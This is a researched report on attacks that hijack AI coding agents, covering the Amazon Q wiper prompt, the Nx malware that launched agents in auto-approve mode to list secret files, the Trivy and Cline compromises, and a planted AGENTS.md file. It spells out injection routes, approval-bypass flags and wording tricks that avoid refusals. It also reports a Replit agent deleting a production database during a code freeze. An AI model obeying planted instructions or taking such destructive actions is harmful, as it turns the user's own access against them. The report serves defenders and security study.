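# Coding agents turned against their users: the Amazon Q wiper prompt and other cases

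## How a coding agent can come to run an attacker's commands

A coding agent is an AI model that works inside a code editor or a command-line program and can read files, edit them and run commands. Examples include Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "fix this failing test", and the agent works through the project until it finishes or gets stuck. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of which are coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Coding agents also account for most of the new attack data.

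Coding agents are useful because they can run commands, such as a test suite, from the developer's own account. The same ability lets them empty a folder or copy a password to a stranger's server. Anyone who controls the text that steers the agent therefore has some control over the machine. In July 2025, Amazon shipped a version of its Q Developer extension that contained an attacker's prompt.

### The loop

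The model in a coding agent takes in text and puts out text. It can only propose shell commands, and a separate program has to run them and return the result, as OpenAI explains in describing its shell tool for developers. Each proposal is a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool, such as "read a file" or "run a shell command", and supplies the details.

A session starts when the program assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the developer's request and any instruction file in the project (such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), which the agent loads as standing guidance. The model answers with a tool call. The program checks the call against its approval rules, runs it if the rules allow, appends the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without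 a tool call.

According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex first runs an approval check, then picks a sandbox, starts the command inside it, and appends the printed output, error messages and exit code to the prompt. If the user rejects the command, Codex sends the rejection back to the model and the loop continues.

Every round resends the earlier rounds, so a file that the agent opened near the start can still influence what the model proposes much later, unless the program has trimmed the history. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. No one can predict the agent's steps in advance either. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, based on a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, notes that the same query will probably lead to different steps each time.

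### What the agent can reach, and what stands in the way

By default, the operating system gives a command from the agent the same permissions as one the developer types. On an ordinary work laptop, the agent can therefore access the source code of every project on the disk, the keys to remote servers, the tokens for publishing packages, and the login that a cloud provider's command-line program keeps in a settings folder. The developer doesn't have to grant access to any of these separately. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes this inheritance of permissive credentials as common among coding agents and names sandboxing as the control that limits it.

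Vendors put several checks between a proposed command and its execution. The simplest is the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow a tool call before it runs. An allowlist specifies which commands the agent may run without asking. Auto-approve mode, which the user turns on through a setting or a command-line flag, turns off these prompts. A sandbox lets a command run but restricts what the command can read, change or connect to.

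Each has a weakness that an attacker can use. Approval prompts depend on a person reading them, and someone who has already clicked "allow" forty times that day is unlikely to read the next one closely. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to AI agents, lists this problem as "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". Tedious prompts also lead people to turn on auto-approve mode. That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to leave an agent working unattended, but it means nobody checks the commands if an attacker gets text in front of the model.

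An allowlist approves commands by their name or opening words, which may reveal little about what they do. A command that runs a project's tests will run whatever code the project's authors put in them. A sandbox is more reliable because nobody has to judge each command as it runs, but it protects only what is outside it. If a task requires network access and a cloud key, the agent must have both inside the sandbox. For agents that run without supervision, NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine with limited network access, and considers a local development container a weaker substitute.

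### Why planted text works

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives instructions, such as the vendor's rules and the developer's request, in the same prompt as data, such as a source file and the output of the last command, and generates its next output from all of it.

A programmer can send a database a query and a customer's name through separate channels, and the database will not run the name as a query, whatever the customer typed. Language models have no separate channel for data. Vendors mark off the parts of the prompt and train their models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a file. This helps, but it is a learned tendency that the model's design does not guarantee. OWASP attributes the manipulation of agents' goals to this "lack of separation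 between data and instructions".

Coding agents are especially exposed because their work involves reading text written by strangers, including README files, documentation, error logs and the source code of third-party packages. NVIDIA's researchers found that Cursor's built-in instructions told the model to prefer reading pull requests (proposed changes to the code) over manually searching the project's history, and described issues (bug reports and requests) as a good source of answers. On a public project, anyone with an account may be able to write a pull request or an issue.

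In an invented example, a developer downloads a small open-source library for converting units and asks a coding agent to get its tests running. The README contains the usual installation notes and, near the bottom, an instruction for AI assistants to run the `date` command before doing anything else. The command is harmless and prints the current date and time.

In the first round, the model receives the request and proposes to read the README. Reading a file inside the project folder breaks no rule, so the program reads it without asking the developer and appends the text to the conversation. The line about `date` is now in the prompt, a few hundred words below the developer's request. The model may ignore the line or tell the developer that it looks odd. It may also propose a tool call to run `date`, because the line looks much like the setup steps around it, which the developer asked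 for.

Suppose the model proposes the call. The program checks only the command. The tool call carries no reliable record of where the command came from, so one from the README looks the same as one from the developer. If `date` is on the allowlist, or auto-approve mode is on, the program runs it at once. Otherwise the program shows an approval prompt, and the developer, who expects to see a few commands, will very likely accept. A sandbox makes no difference because printing the date needs no special access. The output is added to the conversation, and the model goes on to the tests. The developer gets what they wanted, but the agent has also run a command they never requested.

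A command that reads a key file would go through the same sequence as `date`, but a check is more likely to catch it. The model is more likely to refuse, the allowlist is less likely to include the command, and a good sandbox would block access to the file.

Attackers can improve those odds by making the visible step look routine. NVIDIA's researchers tried this on a fake project. When they put a suspicious command in an issue, a demonstration agent from Anthropic ran it, but Cursor warned the user and refused. They then hid the hostile code in a package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project's dependencies. When asked to review the open pull requests, Cursor installed the dependencies to test the change, and the installation ran the code. The researchers assumed that Cursor's auto-run feature was on, and the test dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often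 the same trick would work on a current model. But the weakness does not depend much on the model, because installing dependencies is a normal part of reviewing a change and the command line didn't show what the package would do.

### Three routes to the same result

In the known cases, attackers used three routes, sometimes in combination. Planted text is only one of them, and a defence that blocks one route may do nothing against the others.

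An attacker who already runs code on the developer's machine can start the agent with their own prompt. Malware in packages of Nx, a tool for building software, did this in August 2025. The attacker gains no new permissions, since the malware already runs under the developer's account. But using the agent is convenient, because a sentence in English can replace a purpose-written search program. The search also comes from a program that the developer installed on purpose. The attacker chooses the launch settings too, so if the agent has a flag that turns off approval prompts, the attacker can use it. The model's refusal may then be the only check left inside the agent.

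Alternatively, the developer starts the agent for an honest purpose and planted text redirects it, as in the README example. The attacker needs no access to the machine, only a place to put text where an agent will read it. Security engineers have long called the general pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. OWASP describes the version in which an agent has more privileges than its user. A coding agent usually has the same privileges as the developer, and the author of the planted text has none of them.

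The remaining route bypasses the model. A coding tool loads extensions, updates and settings files, and some settings name programs for it to start. One common kind is an MCP server, which gives an agent extra tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If a hostile project supplies such a setting and the tool acts on it when the developer opens the folder, the attacker's program runs before the model receives any input. An attacker can also bypass the model by slipping code into an update of the tool itself. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software they already trust and install, and OWASP lists it separately as threat T17. Even a model with perfect judgement could not prevent these attacks, and neither could an approval prompt that covers only tool calls. The defences are established software security practices, such as signing releases,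 reviewing changes and refusing to load settings from folders that the user has not chosen to trust.

### Attacks, accidents and OWASP's definitions

Agents also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes such events as safety failures rather than attacks, and records separately whether anyone was harmed.

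The registry holds 487 records of events made public between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 110 concern attacks or attempts in the wild, and 92 of the 110 involved real harm. Another 92 records are failures without an adversary, 87 of them harmful. The other 285 are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, only 5 of which harmed anybody. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating these figures as failure rates, because the registry contains only what somebody chose to publish. The figures do show that it would be misleading to count every alarming headline about an agent as an attack on a user.

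Whether an agent followed an attacker's instructions or made a mistake also affects which defences work. Limits on what the agent can delete help in both cases, but filtering planted text out of a README doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes.

OWASP has more than one definition of tool misuse, and they differ in scope. Its catalogue of agentic threats lists tool misuse as T2 and requires an attacker who uses a misleading prompt or command to trick an agent into using its own tools for harm while "operating within authorized permissions". The last phrase matters most for coding agents, because it means that the attacker doesn't break through a permission check. The agent was already allowed to take the harmful action.

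In December 2025 OWASP (2025) also released a top ten for agentic applications, where the corresponding entry is ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". Chris Hughes, who sat on the list's review board, quotes the definition in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). It covers an agent that stays within its privileges but "applies a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way", whether or not an attacker is involved. A shorter version in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), includes manipulation of the prompt or of privileges.

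*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives Amazon Q as its example of ASI02 and puts Replit under ASI10, "Rogue Agents". Replit's placement is debatable. Hughes quotes ASI10 as covering "malicious or compromised AI agents", but no one had compromised the agent at Replit. The ASI02 definition he quotes, by contrast, gives deleting valuable data as its first example.

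## The wiper prompt in Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Developers can use it through a free extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a popular code editor. On 17 July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained code from an outsider. The code tried to start a coding agent on the user's computer and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The code failed because it contained an error, and no user is known to have lost data.

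Most of the facts come from AWS's security bulletins and from a timeline that Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, pieced together from public GitHub records and published on his blog, mbgsec (2025).

### From a pull request to a release

AWS develops the extension in public on GitHub, so anyone can open a pull request. In mid-2025 a pull request could start an automatic build in CodeBuild, AWS's service for compiling, testing and packaging code. Many projects do this so that maintainers know whether a change passes the tests before reviewing it. But building a project usually means running its code, which in this case came from a stranger.

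CodeBuild also needs a credential to work with GitHub. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the build environment keeps this credential in memory by default. Code running there may therefore be able to copy the memory and find the credential. AWS (2025) confirmed that an attacker had taken access tokens this way for two repositories, the AWS SDK for .NET and the AWS Toolkit for VS Code, which contains the Q extension. AWS discovered the theft while investigating a report of the same weakness from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

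The token was "inappropriately scoped", according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), and it let the attacker commit code directly to the repository without a maintainer's approval. This casts doubt on a popular account in which someone at Amazon reviewed a hostile pull request and merged it. Koi, a company that tracks malicious extensions, gives that account, as does the cloud commentator Corey Quinn in Last Week in AWS, though Quinn was writing before AWS had explained the token.

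The attacker used the token on Sunday 13 July. That morning, an account called lkmanka58 had complained on GitHub that Amazon Q was "a donkey with a keyboard". In the evening, another account, atonaamz, added a backup file to the repository. Bargury found nothing harmful in this addition. At 20:10 UTC, lkmanka58 wrote the wiper prompt into that file, and twenty minutes later added a downloader to the script that packages the extension for release.

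The file with the prompt sat under a tag, a label for one snapshot of the code, so it never had to enter the main branch. The downloader fetched the file from there and replaced one of the extension's source files with it. It did this only when the script was preparing a production release, so Amazon's developers would not have seen the prompt in their own test builds. The commit that added the downloader had the same message and date as a genuine change to the extension. Four days later, at 20:29 UTC on 17 July, AWS released version 1.84.0 with the prompt in it.

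Bargury could not work out how the attacker got an AWS automation account to create the tag, or whether atonaamz was a bystander whose work the attacker used as cover.

### What the code tried to do

When a user opened VS Code, the altered extension tried to launch the Q Developer command-line agent, a separate program. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) identified this call on the day the story broke. One flag in the attacker's command turned on auto-approve mode. According to the documentation for the agent's successor, Kiro, that flag lets the model "use any tool without confirmation". A second flag turned off interactive mode, so the agent wouldn't wait for anyone to type.

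The prompt gave the agent the goal of returning the computer to "a near-factory state". The agent was to start with the user's home folder, leave hidden folders alone and keep a log of what it deleted. It was then to look for saved AWS logins and use them to shut down virtual servers, delete stored files and remove user accounts, consulting the AWS documentation if needed. AWS's command-line program keeps its logins in a hidden folder, so skipping hidden folders would have left them intact for the agent to use, though it is not known whether the attacker intended this.

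A working version of this attack would still have failed on many machines. The extension could start the agent only if the user had also installed the command-line agent and logged in to it. *The essential guide to installing Amazon Q Developer CLI on Windows* (Sueiras, 2025) explains that the agent had no native Windows version, so users had to run it in a Linux environment inside Windows. An extension running in Windows itself would probably not have found it there. To delete anything in the cloud, the agent would also have needed a saved AWS login with permission to delete, which many developers have but a cautious employer may withhold.

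For the attack to work, the model also had to obey the prompt, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it would. Koi analyzed the code in detail but assumed the model would obey. That may be right, since the request would have reached the model as if the user had typed it, and people do sometimes want to reset a machine. But a model might also refuse or question an order to delete someone's home folder and cloud servers. A fair test would need the July 2025 agent with the model it used then, on a disposable computer with a cloud account that holds nothing of value. AWS turned the Q command-line agent into Kiro CLI in November 2025, so testing the current product would reveal little about the old one.

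### Whether the code ran

AWS and Wiz appear to contradict each other on whether the malicious code ran. AWS wrote that it "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". Wiz wrote that the payload failed because of a typo but "did execute on end users' machines". The Stack, a technology news site, likewise reported signs of it on customers' computers.

An entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), resolves most of the conflict. According to Amazon's description there, the injected code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the command-line agent. So the attacker's code did run on users' machines, but it failed to pass the prompt to the agent. AWS's bulletin is right about the wiper but gives the wrong impression of the code meant to launch it.

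AWS has not said in its bulletins what the error was. A syntax error in the extension's own JavaScript would normally have stopped the whole file from loading, so the mistake was more likely in the command the file tried to run. Amazon rated the vulnerability 5.1 out of 10, or medium, but that rating is for code that couldn't work. An attacker with the same access could have delivered a program that copied passwords without involving an agent.

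### The hacker's version

Someone claiming responsibility spoke to 404 Media, the news site that broke the story, for its article *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the hacker had built a wiper "designed to be defective" to see whether Amazon would own up.

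The syntax error fits this claim, but it fits an honest mistake equally well. The best evidence for the claim is the attacker's care elsewhere. Bargury told The Stack that the attacker had studied the build scripts, waited for a Sunday and imitated a harmless commit. Someone that careful could have checked that one command worked. Still, careful programmers often make typos, and nobody has produced evidence of intent. Either way, users had little reason to feel reassured, because their safety depended on an error in the attacker's code.

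The hacker also claimed to have opened a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and to have received administrator credentials in return. Bargury searched GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and found no activity by lkmanka58 in the AWS repository in June. In a follow-up post on mbgsec, he reported that on 13 June the account had created its own repository and tried to use it to obtain an AWS role, a set of temporary permissions.

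The hacker's story could still be true, because the pull request could have come from another account, and AWS later confirmed that the attacker stole the token through a build. The Stack described how such an attacker can add malicious code to a harmless-looking pull request, let the build run and then rewrite the branch to hide the code. But Bargury found no deleted pull requests from June, and he told The Stack that he still had not seen the commit that extracted the token. The hacker's own account is therefore the only source for the late-June date.

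### How long, and how many people

According to Bargury's timeline, AWS staff removed the downloader late on 18 July UTC, in a change with three reviewers, which was unusual for that project. AWS released the clean version, 1.85.0, at 03:58 UTC on 19 July, about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

Press reports give a later date for the clean version. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the clean version followed the next day. Bargury's date is much better supported. It comes from GitHub's timestamps and fits the statement AWS gave to 404 Media, quoted in full in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS recommended version 1.85 in that statement, and the 404 Media story appeared on 23 July, so a release on the 24th would have been too late for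 that advice. Fortune (2025) put the exposure at two days, which is roughly right. Koi's figure of five days counts from the commit on 13 July, when no user could yet have installed the result.

The number of people affected is much harder to determine. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes the update as "exposing nearly a million users to potential harm". That number seems to come from the extension's page in the VS Code Marketplace, which SC Media read as showing more than 964,000 installs since the extension first appeared there. This running total includes people who removed the extension before July 2025, and it can count one person several times if they use several computers.

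People received 1.84.0 if they installed the extension during those 31 hours or so, or if their editor updated it in that time. VS Code updates extensions automatically by default, so many people may have received it. The same mechanism would have replaced 1.84.0 with the clean version the next time it ran. Koi acknowledged that it didn't know how many developers had installed 1.84.0, and AWS gives no count in its bulletins. Only some of the people who received it also had the command-line agent installed and logged in.

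### Whether to call it prompt injection

SC Media and AWSInsider called the attack a prompt injection, as does MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case record, which PromptRiskDB copies in *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q*, classes the step as "direct" injection, meaning that the attacker supplies the prompt to the model instead of hiding it in something the model reads.

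The label is defensible on that definition, but it suggests the wrong defences. This was a supply-chain attack in which the attacker's code would have started the agent and supplied the wiper prompt as its whole request. The agent would have had no legitimate task for planted text to divert. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have treated the prompt as an instruction, because it arrived as one. Amazon Q did have flaws that planted text could exploit, which AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), but this attack did not use them.

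Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the software security company Chainguard, went further and told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He blamed the long-lived token and the lack of protection around the repository. That seems right about the break-in, because every step up to the release would have worked the same way with an extension that didn't use AI.

Koi argues that ordinary malware can do only what its author wrote into it, whereas an agent can work out the details on each machine. The payload in the Q attack was a prompt that left the agent to find the victim's cloud resources, look up the right commands and deal with any errors. The attacker didn't need to know what resources a victim had or write code for each kind. The Nx malware also used agents a month later.

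A conventional script can also use stolen AWS logins immediately, though, so Koi overstates the contrast when it suggests that ordinary malware would send them back to its owner while the agent would use them at once. A script can also delete a home folder in one line, without an installed agent, a valid login to it or a model that follows the prompt. The agent was arguably less reliable for plain destruction. Its advantage would be greater in a task that takes judgement, such as finding the valuable files on an unfamiliar computer.

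### The dispute over disclosure

AWS released the clean version on 19 July and published its first bulletin at 6 pm Pacific time on 23 July, nearly five days later and several hours after the 404 Media story. Quinn complained that AWS had meanwhile withdrawn 1.84.0 from the Marketplace without an advisory or a change-log note. In The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, Kevin McLaughlin wrote that an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers for signs of trouble. A former AWS manager told him the silence was arguably a worse mistake than the malicious code.

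AWS said in a statement to several outlets that security was its "top priority", that it had "quickly mitigated" the attempt and that it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". It said customers could install 1.85 "as an added precaution". The bulletin was firmer, and in the revised version AWS tells customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0 from use. AWS did not explain the delay in the statement or the bulletins, and McLaughlin reported that its spokespeople had not explained it on the record.

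AWS may have stayed silent because the weakness in CodeBuild also affected other customers, and publishing the details sooner could have helped other attackers. It didn't describe the weakness publicly until 25 July, in the bulletin that announced added protections. But AWS could have told people to delete 1.84.0 without explaining how the attacker got in, so this reason would excuse only part of the silence.

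Quinn also doubted that AWS could know that nobody had been harmed. The agent's log of deletions would have stayed on the victim's computer, where AWS couldn't see it. That objection was fair on 23 July, when AWS had given no grounds for its confidence. It is weaker now because AWS bases its assurance on an inspection of the code, and there would have been no deletions to log if the agent never started. Wiz, which has no stake in defending AWS, also concluded that the payload had failed.

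Bargury's complaints have held up better. In its first bulletin, AWS mentioned only "unapproved code modification", and it didn't explain the token until it rewrote the bulletin on 25 July. Even then, it didn't say when the attacker had stolen the token or how long its repositories had been open to the attack. Bargury also said AWS had asked GitHub to delete issues from its repositories, and he wanted to know what else it had asked GitHub to remove. The Stack reported that pull requests and other traces of the attacker were disappearing, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the attacker used the token for anything else.

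### CodeBreach

The incident led Wiz to examine how AWS's other public repositories used CodeBuild. Projects could use a filter to run builds only for pull requests from approved GitHub accounts, each identified by a number. Wiz found four AWS repositories where the filter accepted any account whose number contained an approved number, instead of requiring an exact match.

GitHub assigns account numbers in sequence, about 200,000 a day by Wiz's estimate. Any given six-digit ending comes up once in every million numbers, or roughly every five days. Wiz's researchers waited until a number that the filter would accept was about to come up, then registered a large batch of automated accounts at once and obtained it. They then opened a pull request that fixed a real bug in AWS's software development kit for JavaScript and added a package that searched the build environment for credentials.

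After the Q incident, AWS had changed CodeBuild to stop builds from dumping memory, but the change missed one process. In that process's memory, Wiz found a token that gave it full administrator rights over the repository. By Wiz's analysis, 66% of cloud environments contain this software kit, and so does the web console where customers manage their AWS accounts, so a hostile release could have reached far more people than the Q extension did.

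Wiz stopped there and reported the problem on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within two days, protected the overlooked process in September, and published its account alongside Wiz's in January 2026. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), AWS described the faulty filters as mistakes in individual projects, not a flaw in CodeBuild, and said it found no sign in its logs that anyone else had exploited them. Wiz cautioned that the credentials are still in the build's memory, where an attacker with a suitable Linux exploit could reach them. It recommended that projects run builds for untrusted contributors only after a maintainer has approved them.

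## Attacks on developers through their coding agents, 2025 and 2026

The code that an attacker slipped into Amazon's extension failed to start an agent. About five weeks after AWS replaced that release, malware in another popular developer tool started agents on the computers of people who had only installed a package. The malware also posted the stolen data publicly, so outsiders could count how often the agents had done what the attacker wanted.

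### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Developers download it millions of times a week from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) traces the attack on Nx to a flawed workflow, probably written by Claude Code, that a contributor added to the project's build system on 21 August 2025. Three days later, a malicious commit changed the workflow to send the project's npm publishing token to the attacker's server. Late on 26 August UTC, the attacker began publishing eight malicious versions of Nx, along with malicious versions of several plugins.

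The affected versions appear to have been available on npm for a little over four hours. In Snyk's timeline, the first version appeared at 22:32 UTC and npm removed the affected versions at 02:44. Snyk puts the exposure at about 5 hours and 20 minutes, which seems to include the time until the attacker's access ended at 03:52.

Each malicious version, when installed, ran a script that quit immediately on Windows. On a Mac or Linux machine, the script looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents and, if it found any, started them in auto-approve mode. The command for Amazon Q used the same two switches as the one in the failed wiper.

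In one version of the prompt, the attackers told the agent to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and password files. In others, they asked for configuration files and similar text. The agent was always told to write the files' locations to a list, and most versions included an instruction to leave the contents alone. Ordinary code in the script then opened and copied every file on the list. Leaving the copying to the script hid the theft from the model, because a request to list configuration files gives little sign of malicious intent.

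The script did the rest without an agent. It collected the victim's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), GitHub token and npm token, then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there. It also added a shutdown command to the victim's terminal settings, so that opening a new terminal shut the computer down.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, named after the label on those repositories, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed and that over 2,000 of the secrets were valid. GitHub took the repositories down, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. Someone used such tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, including more than 700 repositories from one organization.

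The agents contributed little to this. In a sample of over a thousand cases, Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Most of those had Claude Code, while roughly 15% had Gemini's agent and 5% had Amazon's. Some agents couldn't run because the account had no credit, the login failed, or Claude Code required the user to approve auto-approve mode first.

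Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it could not search outside the project folder. Many agents that complied searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

Overall, the agents extracted data "in under a quarter of cases". That share probably covers all victims, including those with no agent, since the leaked files came from 250 cases in the sample. If so, the success rate among victims who had an agent was closer to half, though some of those successes yielded nothing of value.

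The agents helped to steal about 20,000 files, which contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no theft of cryptocurrency, the target of the first prompt. The attack's ordinary code collected the GitHub tokens that led to the exposure of private repositories, so the worst of the damage would have happened even on a computer without an agent.

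Wiz suggests that using agents may help malware get past detection but also gives it more ways to fail. The first prompt offered little advantage over a short script, because it was mostly folder names and file-name patterns.

The attacker kept adjusting the prompt, and Wiz found at least three versions across the malicious releases. One described the agent as an authorized penetration tester, someone hired to test security by attacking it, and that phrase led to refusals. The refusal rate in one attack is therefore a poor guide to the next, since a more patient attacker could first test the wording on their own copy of the agent.

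### The Trivy extension, February 2026

Six months later, an attacker used a similar method in the VS Code extension for Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software vulnerabilities. The extension is also on OpenVSX, an open marketplace for editors derived from VS Code. The US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, confirms that version 1.8.12 on OpenVSX contained code to collect and send out sensitive information through a local coding agent.

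In *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, Van der Zee and Burckhardt report finding the code in version 1.8.13 as well, although the official entry names only the earlier version. The code started agents in highly permissive modes to inspect the system and possibly put the results in a GitHub repository. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* lists the targets as Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and Kiro, the successor to the Amazon Q agent. It says the two versions were released on 27 and 28 February and removed on the 28th.

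The attacker gained access with stolen publishing tokens, as in the Nx case. *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* attributes the theft to an AI agent called hackerbot-claw, which reportedly took over Trivy's main repository within 44 minutes and deleted all 178 releases.

There is no known count of the victims or of how often the agents complied. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), a Spanish government copy of the official entry, lists a severity of 10 out of 10. That score reflects what the code could have done on a developer's machine and is not evidence that anyone lost data.

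### Cline, February 2026

Cline is a coding agent available as an editor extension and a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. The bug-sorting agent was the one exposed to hijacking. It ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, and never on users' machines. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands.

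The agent's prompt included the title of the issue, so a stranger could give the agent instructions by writing them in the title. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a test on a copy of the repository, in which the issue title looked like an error message followed by a step to install a package. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and a package can run any code its author chooses during installation.

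That alone would not have let anyone publish a fake version of Cline, because the job that sorted issues had no access to the publishing credentials, as Willison (2026) explains in a commentary also titled *Clinejection*. But that job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run code in the first job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the real files, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases.

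Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan followed up with a second email, a direct message to Cline's chief executive and a final email on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, according to its *Postmortem* (2026).

By then an intruder had probably broken in. Khan found odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of Cacheract, an open-source tool Khan had released for this kind of attack. On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens and found no unauthorized releases.

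Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It says it checked npm's page for its organization's tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page. At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

The only change from the previous version was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, noticed that the release had come from a manual account instead of Cline's automated pipeline and lacked the usual signed proof of origin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the company as saying it detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. Cline released a clean version about eight hours after the tampered one.

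In that time npm recorded about 4,000 downloads, according to StepSecurity figures cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or a little over 4,000 in eight hours, so the number reflects ordinary traffic. It also includes downloads by automated systems, so it is an upper limit on the number of people affected. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked and says that its editor extensions were never affected. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the overall impact as low.

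Cline calls the payload "benign", which is a fair description of OpenClaw, and the added instruction installed it without starting it. But people who had chosen one agent got a second they hadn't asked for, and only the attacker's restraint kept the same token from being used to publish a program that stole their passwords.

It is still not certain that the attacker went through the agent that sorted issues. Khan calls it "the most obvious path" but also says that the first step is unclear. If that was the path, the attacker used one planted sentence, a shared cache and a forgotten token to get unwanted software onto other people's computers. The users' own agents played no part in the attack.

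Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". It has since changed how it publishes to npm. GitHub Actions now authenticates to npm for each release, so the project no longer needs a long-lived token that someone could steal.

### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder, October 2026

Forever Security sells software that monitors and blocks coding agents. On 22 October 2026, its *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the software had stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file got there. No malicious code ran.

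*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a file of about 13 KB that was aimed at Codex. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the attack in a section near the end. That section directed Codex to add an MCP server to its own settings. The server's entry contained a command to install a package through a macOS service, outside Codex's control. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder would have run the command again. The file also directed Codex to start a second session with approval prompts and the sandbox turned off.

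*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the program named in the planted file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone helped, since Codex refused a short request to install a package.

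The researchers also wrote a CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code. In it, they presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. Nobody has reported finding such a file on a victim's computer.

Markovic reports that the researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the two percentages are a poor measure of the difference because the attacks asked for different things. The percentages also don't measure the risk to an ordinary user. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. For the attack to work, the user must start Codex in that folder again while the hostile file is present.

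Forever Security argues that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and built a page that did so. David reports that BleepingComputer, a security news site, tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though with a visible download notice, while Brave asked first. The method works, but there is no evidence that the real attacker used it.

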